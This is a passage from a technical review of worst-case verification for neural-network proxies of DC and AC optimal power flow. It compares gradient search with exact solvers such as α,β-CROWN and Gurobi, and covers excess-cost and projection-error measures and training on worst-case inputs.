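The solver needed α,β-CROWN to establish the true balance violation on each of the four grids. On the 300-bus grid, the search found a violation of 13.64%, but interval arithmetic alone gave an upper bound of 41.33%, too loose to show whether the search's result was good. α,β-CROWN helped less with the lines of the 793-bus grid, where its upper bound was 64.27%, compared with 65.94% from mixed-integer tightening.

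Larger grids are not always harder to solve. Gurobi proved the worst balance violation in 147 seconds on the 1,354-bus grid but needed 7,595 seconds on the 300-bus grid. It failed on the 793-bus grid, whose model has about half as many ReLUs as the 1,354-bus model when clipping is included. These times evidently exclude tightening, because the line problem on the 300-bus grid took 1.59 seconds, less than the 10 seconds spent tightening a single ReLU.

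One speed comparison is hard to interpret. For the lines of the 1,354-bus grid, the paper lists about 7,240 seconds for the two older tightening methods and 2,114 for α,β-CROWN, as if all three had finished. But the upper bounds it reports for the older methods, 9.27% and 4.72%, are well above the true 1.54%.

### The sampling baseline had a smaller budget

The "worst sampled input" in the main table comes from the data set that Nellikkath and colleagues generated to build and test the model, not from a separate attempt to find bad inputs by sampling. Most of the points were training inputs, where errors tend to be smaller. The search benefited from those samples as well as from its own computation.

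The paper does not report the number of gradient steps, so the difference in computation can only be estimated. By the earlier count, a 100-step search takes about as much computation as 200 samples. Fifty such searches would equal about 10,000 further samples, and fifty 500-step searches about 50,000. A fair baseline would draw that many fresh inputs and keep the one with the largest violation.

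More samples would probably not have closed the gap on the 300-bus grid. Venzke and colleagues used 100,000 samples on the same grid, and the largest generator violation they found was still less than a seventh of their worst-case figure. This is only indirect evidence, because they tested other neural networks and a different constraint.

None of these DC-OPF studies compares gradient search with random sampling at an equal budget. In the closest test, Tong and colleagues gave several local searches two hours each on random networks, but did not include random sampling. They also describe a method by Perakis and Tsiourvas that uses the mixed-integer program for local search. It repeatedly moves to the best input in all the linear regions that touch the current one. Each move is at least as good as one that considers a single region, but it takes longer, and the single-region method did better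 on larger networks.

The missing comparison between sampling and gradient search would be easy to run on a grid model. A tester could give both methods the same number of network evaluations, start the gradient searches from random points, and repeat both with several random seeds. Including samples with correlated loads would be sensible, because changing the sampler could affect the result more than drawing more samples.

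### Warm-starting the solver

Warm-starting a solver means giving it a known solution to start from. For a ReLU network, this solution comes from running the network once on the input that the gradient search found. The run gives the value of every neuron and the state of every ReLU, which together with the demands form a complete solution of the mixed-integer program.

The solver can then discard more subproblems. Suppose that one subproblem on the 300-bus grid has an upper bound of 10%. If the largest known violation is the 6.24% from the data set, the solver has to split this subproblem further. If it is the 13.64% from the gradient search, the solver can discard the subproblem at once.

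Warm-starting cannot help with subproblems whose upper bounds exceed the true worst case. Even if the search had returned the exact maximum on the 2,869-bus grid, the solver would still have had to lower its upper bound a long way. Nellikkath and colleagues call the gradient search critical for verification, but they report no run without the warm start. Their results therefore show that the search finds good inputs quickly, but not how much solver time it saves.

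Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, tested a different kind of warm start, which reuses the search tree and cutting planes from an earlier, similar problem. In their tests on classifiers, this significantly reduced solving time in most cases and solved some problems that had previously timed out. They used an open-source solver, SYMPHONY, and caution that their baseline is not state of the art.

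The same idea could be useful for OPF models, because operators may want to verify a model repeatedly. If an operator narrows the range of the loads, everything the solver proved for the wider range remains valid. Retraining the network changes its weights, so the old bounds and cuts may no longer hold, but the solver can still keep the structure of the old tree.

### Checking many constraints in one run

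The 2024 study writes a separate mixed-integer program for each line and takes the largest result. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, found a way to combine the constraints. It relies on the fact that a ReLU can compute the smaller of two numbers:

$$\min(x, y) = x - \max(0,\, x - y)$$

Suppose one generator is 20 MW below its limit and another is 5 MW above its limit. Their margins are 20 and −5, and the formula gives 20 − 25 = −5, the worse of the two. Extra layers at the end of the network compare the margins in pairs and repeat this on the results until only the worst margin remains. For $n$ limits this takes $n - 1$ additional ReLUs. The transformation is exact, and the verifier receives an ordinary network with a single output.

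Chevalier and colleagues tested this on a 300-bus model with 1,000 ReLUs and 68 generator limits, letting each load vary by up to 25% in either direction. They multiplied all the limits by a common factor and, for each factor they tried, asked whether any input could make a generator exceed its scaled limit.

| Generator limits, % of nominal | Violation possible? | Gurobi | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
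| 80 | Yes | 43 s | 6.0 s |
| 90 | Yes | 37 s | 5.6 s |
| 100 | Yes | 35 s | 5.7 s |
| 110 | Yes | 39 s | 5.6 s |
| 120 | No | Unfinished after 1 hour | 18.0 s |

Each run gives only a yes or no answer, but together the runs show that some generator can exceed its nominal limit by more than 10% and that none can exceed it by more than 20%. Further runs between 110% and 120% of the limit would narrow this range.

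The last row matters most, because proving that no violation exists takes longer than finding one. In that row, α,β-CROWN was at least 200 times as fast as Gurobi. Part of this advantage may come from the hardware, since α,β-CROWN is designed to run on a graphics processor and Gurobi's standard algorithms are not. Gurobi also ran without the α,β-CROWN bounds that made a large difference in the 2024 study.

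A gradient search on the same combined objective can miss the worst constraint, as in the example of lines A and B. A complete verifier avoids this because it continues until it has ruled out every branch. But the combined run does not show the operator how far each of the other generators could exceed its limit.

Some power system questions also involve equations outside the neural network, such as whether the predicted dispatch would remain safe after the loss of any one line. Chevalier and colleagues showed how to add such equations to the verifier's objective with multipliers, much as α,β-CROWN handles its branching conditions. They tested this only on a four-bus grid and without branching. For four of the line-limit settings, the bound was too loose to prove safety, although Gurobi confirmed that the model was safe in every case.

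### Does training on the worst inputs help?

Bad inputs found by a solver or a search can then be used in training. *Closing the Loop* (2022) proposed using the mixed-integer program to find regions where a network makes certain predictions, and adding points from those regions to the training data.

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, include the worst-case violation in the training loss. At each iteration, Gurobi finds the worst generator violation. The method then fixes the ReLU states at that input, which turns the mixed-integer program into a linear one, and computes how the violation changes with the weights. This calculation uses only the last layer's weights, because in most cases they influenced the violation 8 to 10 times as much as those of any other layer.

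The table compares the worst generator violations for DC-OPF, in MW. The penalty method discourages violations only at the training inputs. The last column repeats the figures from Venzke and colleagues given at the beginning, which are for the same grids and range of demand.

| Grid | Plain network | Penalty at training inputs | Solver in training | Venzke and colleagues, plain networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
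| 39 buses | 741 | 459 | 419 | 271 |
| 57 buses | 1,708 | 1,230 | 361 | 24 |
| 118 buses | 2,374 | 2,334 | 1,801 | 998 |
| 162 buses | 12,202 | 11,418 | 6,985 | 1,563 |

Using the solver in training reduced the worst case by 24% to 79% compared with the plain network, without increasing the average error. On the two larger grids, the ordinary penalty reduced the worst case very little. This fits the theory, because a penalty at sampled inputs does not cover the corners that the samples miss.

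However, the networks of Venzke and colleagues had smaller worst-case violations on all four grids without any such training. They had 50 neurons per layer instead of 15 and about eleven times as many training inputs. The two studies also differ in other ways, such as how they treat the slack generator, but the comparison suggests that a larger network and more data can matter more than the solver. On the 162-bus grid, the improved network could still exceed a generator's limit by almost the maximum demand of 7,239 MW.

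The same study applied the method to AC-OPF. The solver could still compute exact worst cases because the study considered only generator limits, which apply directly to the network's outputs. The worst violation fell from 42 MW to zero on the 39-bus grid, but only by 23% on the 162-bus grid. Training took one to two hours, compared with three to five minutes for a standard network. A faster version, which adjusts a network after ordinary training, added 10 to 15 minutes and reduced the worst violation by 20% to 30%. On the 162-bus grid, the violation began to rise again after 25 iterations, so stopping early was important.

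Three months later, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees*, returned to the simpler idea of adding data. They interrupted training at intervals and used the solver to find the worst input. They used a second mixed-integer program to measure how far from this input the violation stayed nearly as large, and drew 1,000 new training points from that neighbourhood. They trained on the constraint violations at these points, without solving AC-OPF to get the correct answers.

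The study gave the comparison network 2,000 additional random points, so a larger data set alone could not explain the advantage of the targeted points. With the targeted points, the worst generator violation, measured in MVA (the unit for real and reactive power combined), was lower on all four grids: 4.18 instead of 6.08 on the 39-bus grid, 304 instead of 1,280 on the 57-bus grid, 600 instead of 1,879 on the 118-bus grid, and 5,212 instead of 7,552 on the 162-bus grid. The average error was also slightly lower on every grid.

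The neighbourhoods were small. On the 118-bus grid, the inputs with nearly the worst violation differed from the worst input by at most 4% of nominal load, while each load can vary by 40%. The grid has 99 loads, each with its own real and reactive demand, so random points have practically no chance of landing that close to the worst input, which would explain why the control network improved so little.

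The improvement in both studies is credible because an exact solver measured the worst-case violation after training. If gradient search had been used instead, a smaller violation could also have meant that training had made the network harder to search, for instance by creating flat areas.

Training does not need the exact worst input, though. Any input with a large violation is useful, and on the 300-bus grid the gradient search came within 5% of the worst case. A tester could therefore use the search during training and keep the solver for the final check, but neither study tried this. Giraud and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2024 study, later removed the solver from training by instead penalising upper bounds from CROWN.

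## Experiments that measure excess cost and the correction needed

In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, the model under test can't violate the power balance or a generator's limits, because two repair steps follow the network. The first clips each generator's output to its limits. The second adds the same amount to every output, clipping again where necessary, until total generation equals demand. Suppose three generators with a limit of 100 MW each have predicted outputs of 90, 60 and 20 MW, and demand is 210 MW. Adding 15 MW to each gives 100, 75 and 35 MW, because the first generator stops at its limit.

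The model can still overload a line, but each megawatt of overload adds a fixed penalty to the cost. A bad prediction therefore shows up as an optimality gap, the extra cost of the prediction over the cheapest possible decision. Write $C(d, p)$ for the cost of generation $p$ at demand $d$, penalties included, and $\Phi(d)$ for the lowest possible cost. The worst case is then

$$\max_{d \in \mathcal D} \; C(d, p(d)) - \Phi(d)$$

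A large gap can come from running expensive generators, overloading lines, or both. Its dollar value also depends on the overload penalty. If the worst gap consists mostly of overload, doubling the penalty roughly doubles the gap. A tester concerned about line overloads should also report the overload at the worst input in megawatts.

### The gradient of the optimal cost

A search for the largest constraint violation never needs the true optimum, but a search for the largest gap does. If it followed the predicted cost alone, it would mostly just raise demand, since more demand costs more to serve under any model. The gradient it needs is

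$$\nabla_d\, C(d, p(d)) - \nabla \Phi(d)$$

If one more megawatt at some bus adds 50 dollars to the predicted cost and 48 to the optimal cost, the gap grows by only 2 dollars.

Solving the OPF problem at the current input gives the second term, because the solver also returns dual values, the rates at which the optimal cost rises with demand at each bus. But 200 searches of 500 steps would take 100,000 solves. In *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026) do call a solver for the optimal value during their gradient-free search.

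*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* avoids these solves by using the fact that the optimal cost of DC-OPF is a convex function of demand. It is convex because averaging the best decisions for two demand patterns gives decisions that serve the average demand, respect every limit, and cost no more than the average of the two costs. The optimal cost at the average demand can't be higher than that.

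A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. A solved case $d_i$ with optimal cost $\Phi(d_i)$ and dual values $\lambda_i$ supplies one such plane, and the highest plane at each point gives an approximation from below:

$$\hat\Phi(d) = \max_i \left[ \Phi(d_i) + \lambda_i^\top (d - d_i) \right] \le \Phi(d)$$

Suppose a grid has a cheap generator at 10 dollars per MWh and an expensive one at 50, each with a limit of 100 MW. Serving 60 MW for an hour costs 600 dollars, and the next megawatt costs 10, so the tangent is $10d$. Serving 150 MW costs 3,500 dollars, and the next megawatt costs 50, so the tangent is $50d - 4{,}000$. The two lines cross at 100 MW, and the higher one equals the optimal cost at every demand. With only the first line, the estimate at 150 MW would be 1,500 dollars, 2,000 too low.

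The experiments used planes from 50,000 solved cases. Training does not use solved examples, so solving these cases requires extra computation. However, the optimal cost depends on the grid and not on the neural network, so the same planes can be used for every model of that grid.

If the estimate of the optimal cost is too low, the gap looks too large. The search may then climb towards inputs where the planes fit badly instead of inputs where the model predicts badly. This is most likely near the corners of the domain, since few of the 50,000 randomly sampled cases lie there. The estimated gap is therefore not a valid lower bound on the worst case, and the tester has to solve the OPF problem once at the final input to get the true gap there.

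### One level instead of two

An exact solver must also handle the optimal cost. In the natural two-level formulation, the outer problem chooses the demand and the inner problem finds the cheapest decision for that demand. Venzke and colleagues included worst-case excess cost among their guarantees in 2020. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* takes the two-level formulation from *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*.

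Commercial solvers don't accept two-level problems directly, so the usual approach replaces the inner problem with conditions that hold only at its optimum. One condition is that each limit is either reached or has a dual value of zero. Encoding this choice adds one binary variable per limit to those that encode the network.

The compact formulation drops these conditions and asks only that the second decision $y$ be feasible:

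$$\max_{d \in \mathcal D,\; y} \; C(d, p(d)) - C(d, y) \quad \text{subject to } y \text{ feasible for } d$$

This problem has the same optimum as the two-level version. Suppose that at some demand the prediction costs 1,000 dollars and the cheapest decision costs 900. If the solver picks a $y$ that costs 950, the difference is 50, and switching to the cheapest decision raises it to 100. Any solution where $y$ is not the cheapest decision can be improved this way, so it can't be the maximum. An unfinished run still gives a lower bound on the largest gap, because every feasible pair of demand and $y$ gives a difference no larger than the true gap at that demand.

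On the 1,354-bus grid, the compact formulation reduced the number of binary variables from 7,281 to 1,353. On the 300-bus grid, with the common load factor varying by 2%, it reduced the solving time from 1,303 to 421 seconds. Neither formulation finished on the 1,354-bus grid within six hours, but the compact one found gaps about four to eight times as large. Its upper bounds were only 3% to 12% lower.

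The argument does not rely on convexity, so it also covers problems with whole-number decisions, where the older approach's optimality conditions are not available. The paper demonstrates this on the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack under a weight limit. The solver verified models with 10 items in under a second but ran out of time with 80 items and 10% variation. The tangent planes do not apply to these problems, because the optimal value need not be convex.

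### Results on the 300-bus grid

The loads in these tests share the common factor described earlier, and the size of the domain depends on how far that factor may move from 1. At 0% the factor is fixed at 1, but each load can still deviate individually by up to 5%, so the domain is more than a single point. The table gives the largest gap in dollars. The solver's figures are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

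| Variation of common factor | Search | Time | Solver's best | Time | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 544,924 | 5 s | 546,038 | 63 s | same |
| 1% | 562,348 | 7 s | 564,263 | 166 s | same |
| 2% | 572,166 | 37 s | 572,464 | 421 s | same |
| 5% | 572,166 | 49 s | 651,164 | 10,508 s | same |
| 10% | 572,166 | 41 s | 596,983 | 6 h limit | 3.82 million |
| 20% | 572,166 | 18 s | 582,808 | 6 h limit | 9.29 million |

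In the three smallest domains, the search came within 0.4% of the proven worst case. It was also fast. At 1% variation, it took 7 seconds to reach a gap that the solver needed 115 seconds to match. But the search ran on 200 threads and the solver on 16, so in total processing the two were fairly close, at about 1,400 and 1,800 thread-seconds. (This is only a rough comparison, since threads can share a processor core.)

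At 5% variation, the search found a worst case of $572,166, 12% below the true worst case of $651,164. It returned the same figure to the cent in the four largest domains, so it probably found the same input each time. The solver exceeded that figure after 15 minutes but took nearly three hours to finish the proof.

The true worst case cannot be smaller in a larger domain, even though the solver's results in the last two rows are lower. Every demand pattern allowed at 5% variation is also allowed at 10% and 20%, including the one with a gap of 651,164 dollars, so the true worst case in both rows is at least that large. The search fell short of the true worst case by at least 12% in both domains, and the solver's averages fell short by at least 8% and 10%, though an individual run may have come closer.

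A tester can prevent such a drop with almost no extra computation by working from the smallest domain to the largest and carrying forward the best input found so far. That would have given the solver a gap of at least 651,164 dollars at 10% and 20%. It would not have helped the search, whose best input at 5% had a gap of only 572,166 dollars. A tester can also easily detect a missed worst case, without an exact solver, by checking whether the reported lower bounds fall as the domain grows.

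### Much larger misses on smaller grids

The 300-bus results in the three smallest domains make the search look better than it is. The paper's appendix covers grids of 57 and 118 buses, where the solver proved every worst case within a minute. The table shows the gap the search found as a share of the true worst case.

| Variation of common factor | 57 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
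| 0% | 90% | 12% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 97% | 58% | 99.7% |
| 2% | 95% | 48% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 96% | 32% | 88% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% | at most 88% |
| 20% | 40% | 9% | at most 88% |

On the 118-bus grid at 10% variation, the search found a gap of 5,449 dollars, when the true worst case was 68,556 dollars. It also had no useful speed advantage. The search took 6.3 seconds, while the solver found a gap at least as large after 6.7 seconds and proved the worst case after 14.

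The paper doesn't explain these misses. They may occur because a line becomes overloaded only in the larger domain, which would fit the jump in the true worst case on this grid from 14,330 dollars at 5% variation to 68,556 dollars at 10%. The penalty is zero until the flow reaches the line's limit, so, like a line violation cut off at zero, it gives the search no gradient towards an overload. The misses could also come from tangent planes that fit badly near the corners or from ordinary local maxima.

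Searching separately on the signed margins of the lines, then computing the gap at the inputs found, would help to tell these causes apart. It would also be a sensible addition to any search for excess cost when overloads carry a large penalty.

### Results on the 1,354-bus grid

On the largest grid the order reverses, and the search beats the solver in every domain. The table again gives gaps in dollars, and its fourth column shows what the solver found in six hours when it started from the search's result.

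| Variation of common factor | Search | Solver alone | Solver after search | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 380,674 | 360,032 | 380,758 | 26 million |
| 1% | 399,441 | 365,498 | 399,580 | 35 million |
| 2% | 403,726 | 369,678 | 406,165 | 45 million |
| 5% | 403,726 | 371,525 | 406,165 | 74 million |
| 10% | 571,253 | 353,196 | 571,716 | 130 million |
| 20% | 571,253 | 359,722 | 578,732 | 236 million |

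The search took at most 86 seconds and found gaps 6% to 62% larger than those the solver found alone in six hours. The solver's figure at 10% variation is below its figure at 5%. The 10% range includes every case in the 5% range, so the solver must have missed the worst case here too.

Starting from the search's result helped the solver considerably on this grid, whereas on the 300-bus grid it changed the solver's final result by less than a dollar. Even with this help, the solver improved on the search's result by only 0.02% to 1.3%. The paper notes how small this improvement is, but the solver is a weak check here, as it was for the balance violations on the largest grids.

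The upper bounds are between 68 and 413 times the gap that the search found, so the true worst case remains uncertain. At 20% variation, it lies between $579,000 and $236 million. The bounds may be loose partly because the solver tightened them with linear programs instead of α,β-CROWN, which had made a large difference for the balance violations of DC-OPF models. The paper names α,β-CROWN as future work.

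### The smallest correction that restores feasibility

Excess cost is a natural measure for a model with repair steps. For a model without them, an operator may want to know how far the prediction would have to move before the grid could use it. Tekeler (2026), in *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, defines the maximum projection error as the largest such correction over the input domain:

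$$\max_{d \in \mathcal D} \; \min_{y \text{ feasible for } d} \; \| p(d) - y \|$$

The correction can be larger than any single violation. Suppose two generators each have a limit of 100 MW, demand is 200 MW, and the model predicts outputs of 112 and 80 MW. The first generator exceeds its limit by 12 MW, and total output is 8 MW short of demand. But the only feasible decision is 100 MW from each, so the second generator's output has to rise by 20 MW. A tester who looks at the violations one at a time would underestimate the correction.

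The trick behind the compact formulation doesn't work for the correction needed. When the solver maximises excess cost, it already chooses the lowest-cost $y$, so the formulation doesn't have to enforce that choice. For the correction, the outer problem maximises the distance from the prediction while the inner problem minimises it. If the solver could choose any feasible $y$, it would choose one far from the prediction and overstate the correction.

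Tekeler therefore uses duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum, so that the two levels can merge into one. The resulting problem is harder because its objective multiplies dual values by quantities that depend on the demand, and both are unknown. The solver has to use spatial branch and bound, which divides the ranges of these unknowns into smaller and smaller pieces. Even with tighter bounds on the network's outputs from a CROWN-type verifier, the solver found and proved the optimum only on grids of 3 and 14 buses. On 37 buses, the smallest remaining gap between its bounds was 55%.

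Exact methods for this measure have so far worked only on very small grids, so gradient search is an obvious candidate for larger ones. Each step would solve one small optimisation problem to find the nearest feasible decision, and the dual values of that problem would give the gradient. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies local search to a related measure, the customer demand that an operator must still cut after adjusting the generators as well as possible.

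### The objection that worst-case screening is too pessimistic

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* argues against using worst-case tests like these to decide in advance whether to trust a model. Models with an average gap under 1% can have worst-case gaps above 100%, so screening would reject models that are almost always good. The paper proposes checking each prediction as it is made and calling an ordinary solver whenever the check fails.

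The check needs a lower bound on the optimal cost at the current demand, which duality provides quickly. In the grid with the two generators at 10 and 50 dollars per MWh and a demand of 150 MW, the bound can be calculated from any electricity price, such as 45 dollars per MWh. Selling the power for an hour at this price brings in 6,750 dollars. The cheap generator can make a profit of at most 35 dollars on each of its 100 MW, and the expensive one can't make a profit. Total profit is therefore at most 3,500 dollars, so serving the demand costs at least 6,750 − 3,500 = 3,250 dollars.

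Suppose the model predicts 90 MW from the cheap generator and 60 MW from the expensive one, at a cost of 3,900 dollars. The certificate shows that the gap is at most 650 dollars. The optimal cost is 3,500 dollars, so the true gap is 400, and a price of 50 dollars would have given a bound of exactly 400. A badly chosen price can make a good prediction fail the check, which leads to an unnecessary call to the solver, but it can never make a bad prediction pass.

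In the full method, a second network outputs the prices, including one for each line, and a formula completes them so that the bound is always valid. Training uses a smoothed version of this formula, which Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024) developed in *Dual Interior Point Optimization Learning*.

Each tangent plane is one of these bounds, computed from a stored set of prices. The gradient search picks the best of 50,000 stored sets at every step, while the second network generates a new set for each demand. The planes could therefore also certify individual predictions, though probably less tightly.

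### Speed-ups and what they require

The experiments use three grids, each with a batch of 240,000 demand patterns, enough for 10,000 scenarios of a 24-hour day. The comparison solver ran on ordinary processors, and its time was calculated as if 24 of them had shared the work perfectly. The table shows how many times faster the combined method was at three tolerances. A prediction passes if its certified gap is within the tolerance.

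| Grid | Training target | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | Smallest average gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 buses | Gap below 1% | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 buses | Smallest average gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 buses | Gap below 1% | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 buses | Smallest average gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 buses | Gap below 1% | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

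The second training target ignores any gap that is already below 1%, so training concentrates on the cases that would need the solver. This helps at tolerances of 1% and above, but at 0.5% it can make results much worse, because nothing in training pushes a gap of 0.9% lower. On the 1,354-bus grid, the speed-up of 1.9 implies that the solver had to do about half the work.

By contrast, a speed-up of 925 on the 9,241-bus grid leaves the solver time for only a few dozen of the 240,000 cases, if those cases took an average time to solve. This supports the objection, at least for demand patterns like those in the test, because inputs that need the solver are very rare, even though the worst input may be very bad.

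The speed-ups exclude training, which took between 28 and 70 minutes. On the 9,241-bus grid, the solver needs about 12 minutes per batch, so training takes as long as solving six batches. On the 1,354-bus grid, training takes as long as solving 18 batches. The method is therefore most useful for large simulations that an operator repeats often. The networks also ran on a powerful graphics processor, so part of the speed-up comes from the hardware.

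The guarantee holds at every input. If a gradient search found inputs where the certificate fails, the combined method would still return good decisions for them, but it would take as long as the solver. Losing the speed-up could matter in a risk study, where the stressed hours are the most interesting and may also be the ones in which the model does worst.

The certificate also covers only total cost, so a small overload can pass if its penalty fits within the tolerance. An operator who can't accept any overload needs a separate check. The method also requires that the model's decisions satisfy every hard constraint, that the second network's prices always give a valid bound, and that a solver be available for the cases that fail. An operator without a solver still has to know the worst case in advance. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* treats the certificate and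 worst-case verification as complementary, since the certificate gives a guarantee for a single input and worst-case verification gives one for a whole domain.

Finally, the problem has to be convex, as DC-OPF is. For AC-OPF, duality gives a bound on a simplified convex version of the problem, whose optimal cost can be lower than the true optimal cost. Even a perfect prediction could then fail the check, because the certified gap would include the error of the simplification.

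## Experiments on AC power flow, where the true worst case is unknown

In DC-OPF, everything outside the neural network is linear, so an exact solver can sometimes prove the worst case. Real grids run on alternating current (AC), and the AC equations are nonlinear because they multiply unknown voltages together. For most AC models, researchers therefore know only that the worst case lies between a violation found at an actual input and a proven upper bound, which can be very far apart.

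### What the AC equations add

The DC approximation covers only active power, the kind that does useful work. The AC equations also include reactive power, which oscillates between the grid and its equipment, and voltages, which DC-OPF holds constant. A learned model can therefore also break limits on reactive power and voltage. Engineers express these quantities "per unit", as multiples of a reference value, so a voltage of 0.94 per unit is 94% of the nominal voltage. Test grids usually use 100 MW as the reference value for power, so 3.7 per unit is 370 MW, or 370 megavars (MVAr) for reactive power.

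An AC voltage has a magnitude and an angle, which one can also write as two components, $v^r$ and $v^i$. The currents $i^r$ and $i^i$ are weighted sums of the voltages in the grid. Power is voltage times current, so the active power $p$ and reactive power $q$ that enter the grid at a bus are

$$p = v^r i^r + v^i i^i, \qquad q = v^i i^r - v^r i^i$$

Both are quadratic in the voltages, and both have to equal generation minus demand at every bus.

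A gradient search can handle AC power flow. If the network predicts every voltage, the violation is still an explicit formula that software can differentiate. If it predicts only the generator settings, a solver has to compute the voltages first, which makes each step of the search slower.

The equations can also amplify small errors. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with a reactance (its opposition to alternating current) of only 0.0002 per unit. An error of 0.01 in the voltage across this line changes the current by about 50 per unit. A neural network can therefore predict voltages to within 1% and still imply an impossible current.

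### Why exact verification rarely finishes

A mixed-integer linear program can represent a ReLU exactly, but not a product of two unknowns. To bound a product $xy$, a solver encloses it between planes that depend on the ranges of $x$ and $y$. The error is largest at the midpoint of both ranges, where it equals a quarter of the product of their widths. If two voltage components can each lie anywhere between −1.1 and 1.1, the planes allow a product of 1.21 when both are zero. If both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the error is at most 0.01.

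The solver therefore has to split the voltage ranges into small pieces, as well as splitting each ReLU into its active and inactive cases. Making the pieces of the wide range as narrow as the second range takes 11 pieces per component, or 121 combinations for a pair of components, and even a 14-bus grid has 27 components.

*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an attempt to find the worst line violation of an AC-OPF model on a 39-bus grid. The solver could not finish in five hours. The exact AC-OPF results described earlier covered only generator limits, which involve no products of variables.

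Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis tried to get tighter upper bounds on the worst-case errors of small networks, with 25 to 100 ReLUs, that predict powers and currents from voltages. Their method replaces the products and binary variables with a convex relaxation, then repeatedly adds the constraints that the latest solution violates most. They gave Gurobi the same amount of time to solve the original problem. For errors in active power, Gurobi's upper bound was on average 2 to 10 times as large as theirs on grids of 14, 57 and 118 buses, and about 950 times as large on 200 buses. In some cases Gurobi's bound was tighter. These ratios compare two upper bounds, so they don't show how close either is to the true worst case.

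Gurobi completely solved the problem of finding how far a neural network for a 57-bus system could overestimate the squared voltage at one bus. The objective is the prediction minus a sum of squares. Once the ReLU states are fixed, every local maximum of this objective is also a global maximum, so the solver doesn't need to split the voltage ranges. This isn't true when finding how far the network could underestimate the squared voltage.

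### Searching the network and the grid equations together

When the worst case cannot be proven, a local search can still provide a lower bound on it. Parker searched for large errors in CANOS-PF, a graph neural network with 7.5 million parameters, on a 14-bus grid. The network passes information between neighbouring buses along the lines 15 times. It predicts the state of the grid for given demands and generator settings, not the cheapest decision, so it is not strictly a learned optimisation model. Parker therefore measured prediction errors instead of constraint violations, but the method would work for either.

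Let $x$ be the inputs, $\hat y_i(x)$ one of the network's predictions, and $y_i$ the true value according to the AC equations. The search for the largest error is

$$\max_{x,\,y} \; \hat y_i(x) - y_i \quad \text{subject to } y \text{ solving the AC equations for } x, \;\; L \le x \le U$$

Swapping the two terms of the objective gives the largest error in the other direction.

Parker solved this problem with IPOPT, an open-source interior-point solver. IPOPT adjusts the inputs and the state of the grid together, whereas a projected gradient search changes only the inputs and computes everything else from them. The AC equations don't have to hold at the start, because the solver gradually removes the mismatch.

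IPOPT also replaces clipping with a term in the objective that keeps the search away from the limits. For example, to maximise $d$ subject to $d \le 1$, it would maximise $d + \mu \log(1-d)$, which peaks at $d = 1 - \mu$, or 0.9 when $\mu = 0.1$ and 0.99 when $\mu = 0.01$. The solver shrinks $\mu$ step by step and so approaches the limit from the inside. Each step uses second derivatives as well as the gradient, so the solver can adjust to the problem's curvature. A graphics processor computes the neural network's derivatives, so Parker did not have to write out the network's millions of parameters as constraints.

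Of the 28 searches, 23 converged, taking 92 seconds on average. The largest error in reactive power was 3.7 per unit. For voltage magnitudes it was 0.08, which is serious because the lowest voltage allowed on this grid is 0.94. The voltage errors tended to be larger when the network overestimated the voltage than when it underestimated it. Overestimates are dangerous if the true voltage is already low, because the operator gets no warning.

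### The smallest change that hides an unsafe voltage

Parker's other formulation starts from a training case $x_0$ and looks for the smallest change that makes the network report a safe voltage when the true one is unsafe:

$$\min_{x,\,y} \; \|x - x_0\|_1 \quad \text{subject to } \hat y_i(x) \ge 0.94, \;\; y_i \le 0.90$$

The AC equations and the input limits apply as before. $\|x - x_0\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs, which favours solutions that change only a few of them.

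Parker ran the search for nine buses and ten training cases. Of the 90 runs, 64 converged, and most of those needed changes to at most two inputs. In one case, a change of 0.04 per unit to the voltage setting at a single bus was enough. The search is local, so a smaller harmful change may exist.

Many of the solutions set generator voltages close to their lower limit of 0.94. Parker suggests adding more training cases near this limit, which is the same remedy as adding points around the worst inputs of an OPF model.

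The network's errors are far larger on the inputs found with both formulations than on any training case. The highest mean squared error on the 48,600 training cases was 0.0004, while the 87 inputs that the searches found averaged 0.7. However, a network usually does best on its own training data, and Parker did not compare the search with fresh random samples from the same input range. With so few inputs free to vary, random sampling might also have found fairly large errors.

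### What fixed demands and ReLUs mean for these results

Parker fixed every demand at its nominal value in the largest-error problem and at its value in the training case in the other problem. Only generator outputs and voltage settings could vary, so the experiment shows how the network responds to unusual generator settings but not to unusual demand. If the demands could vary too, the largest error would be at least as large.

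The ReLUs are a problem for the solver because IPOPT assumes smooth functions, and the slope of a ReLU network changes abruptly at the border of a linear region. Inside a region, the second derivatives of a pure ReLU network are zero, so they carry no information about the change. Parker calls it surprising that 74% of the runs converged.

A run that fails to converge doesn't show that the network is accurate. Some training cases had nine successful runs out of nine, and others had only three. Parker takes this as a sign that some cases are more vulnerable, but the solver may just have had more trouble with certain cases. An input from a failed run may still be useful, because a tester can move it inside the limits, run the network, solve the AC equations there and record the error.

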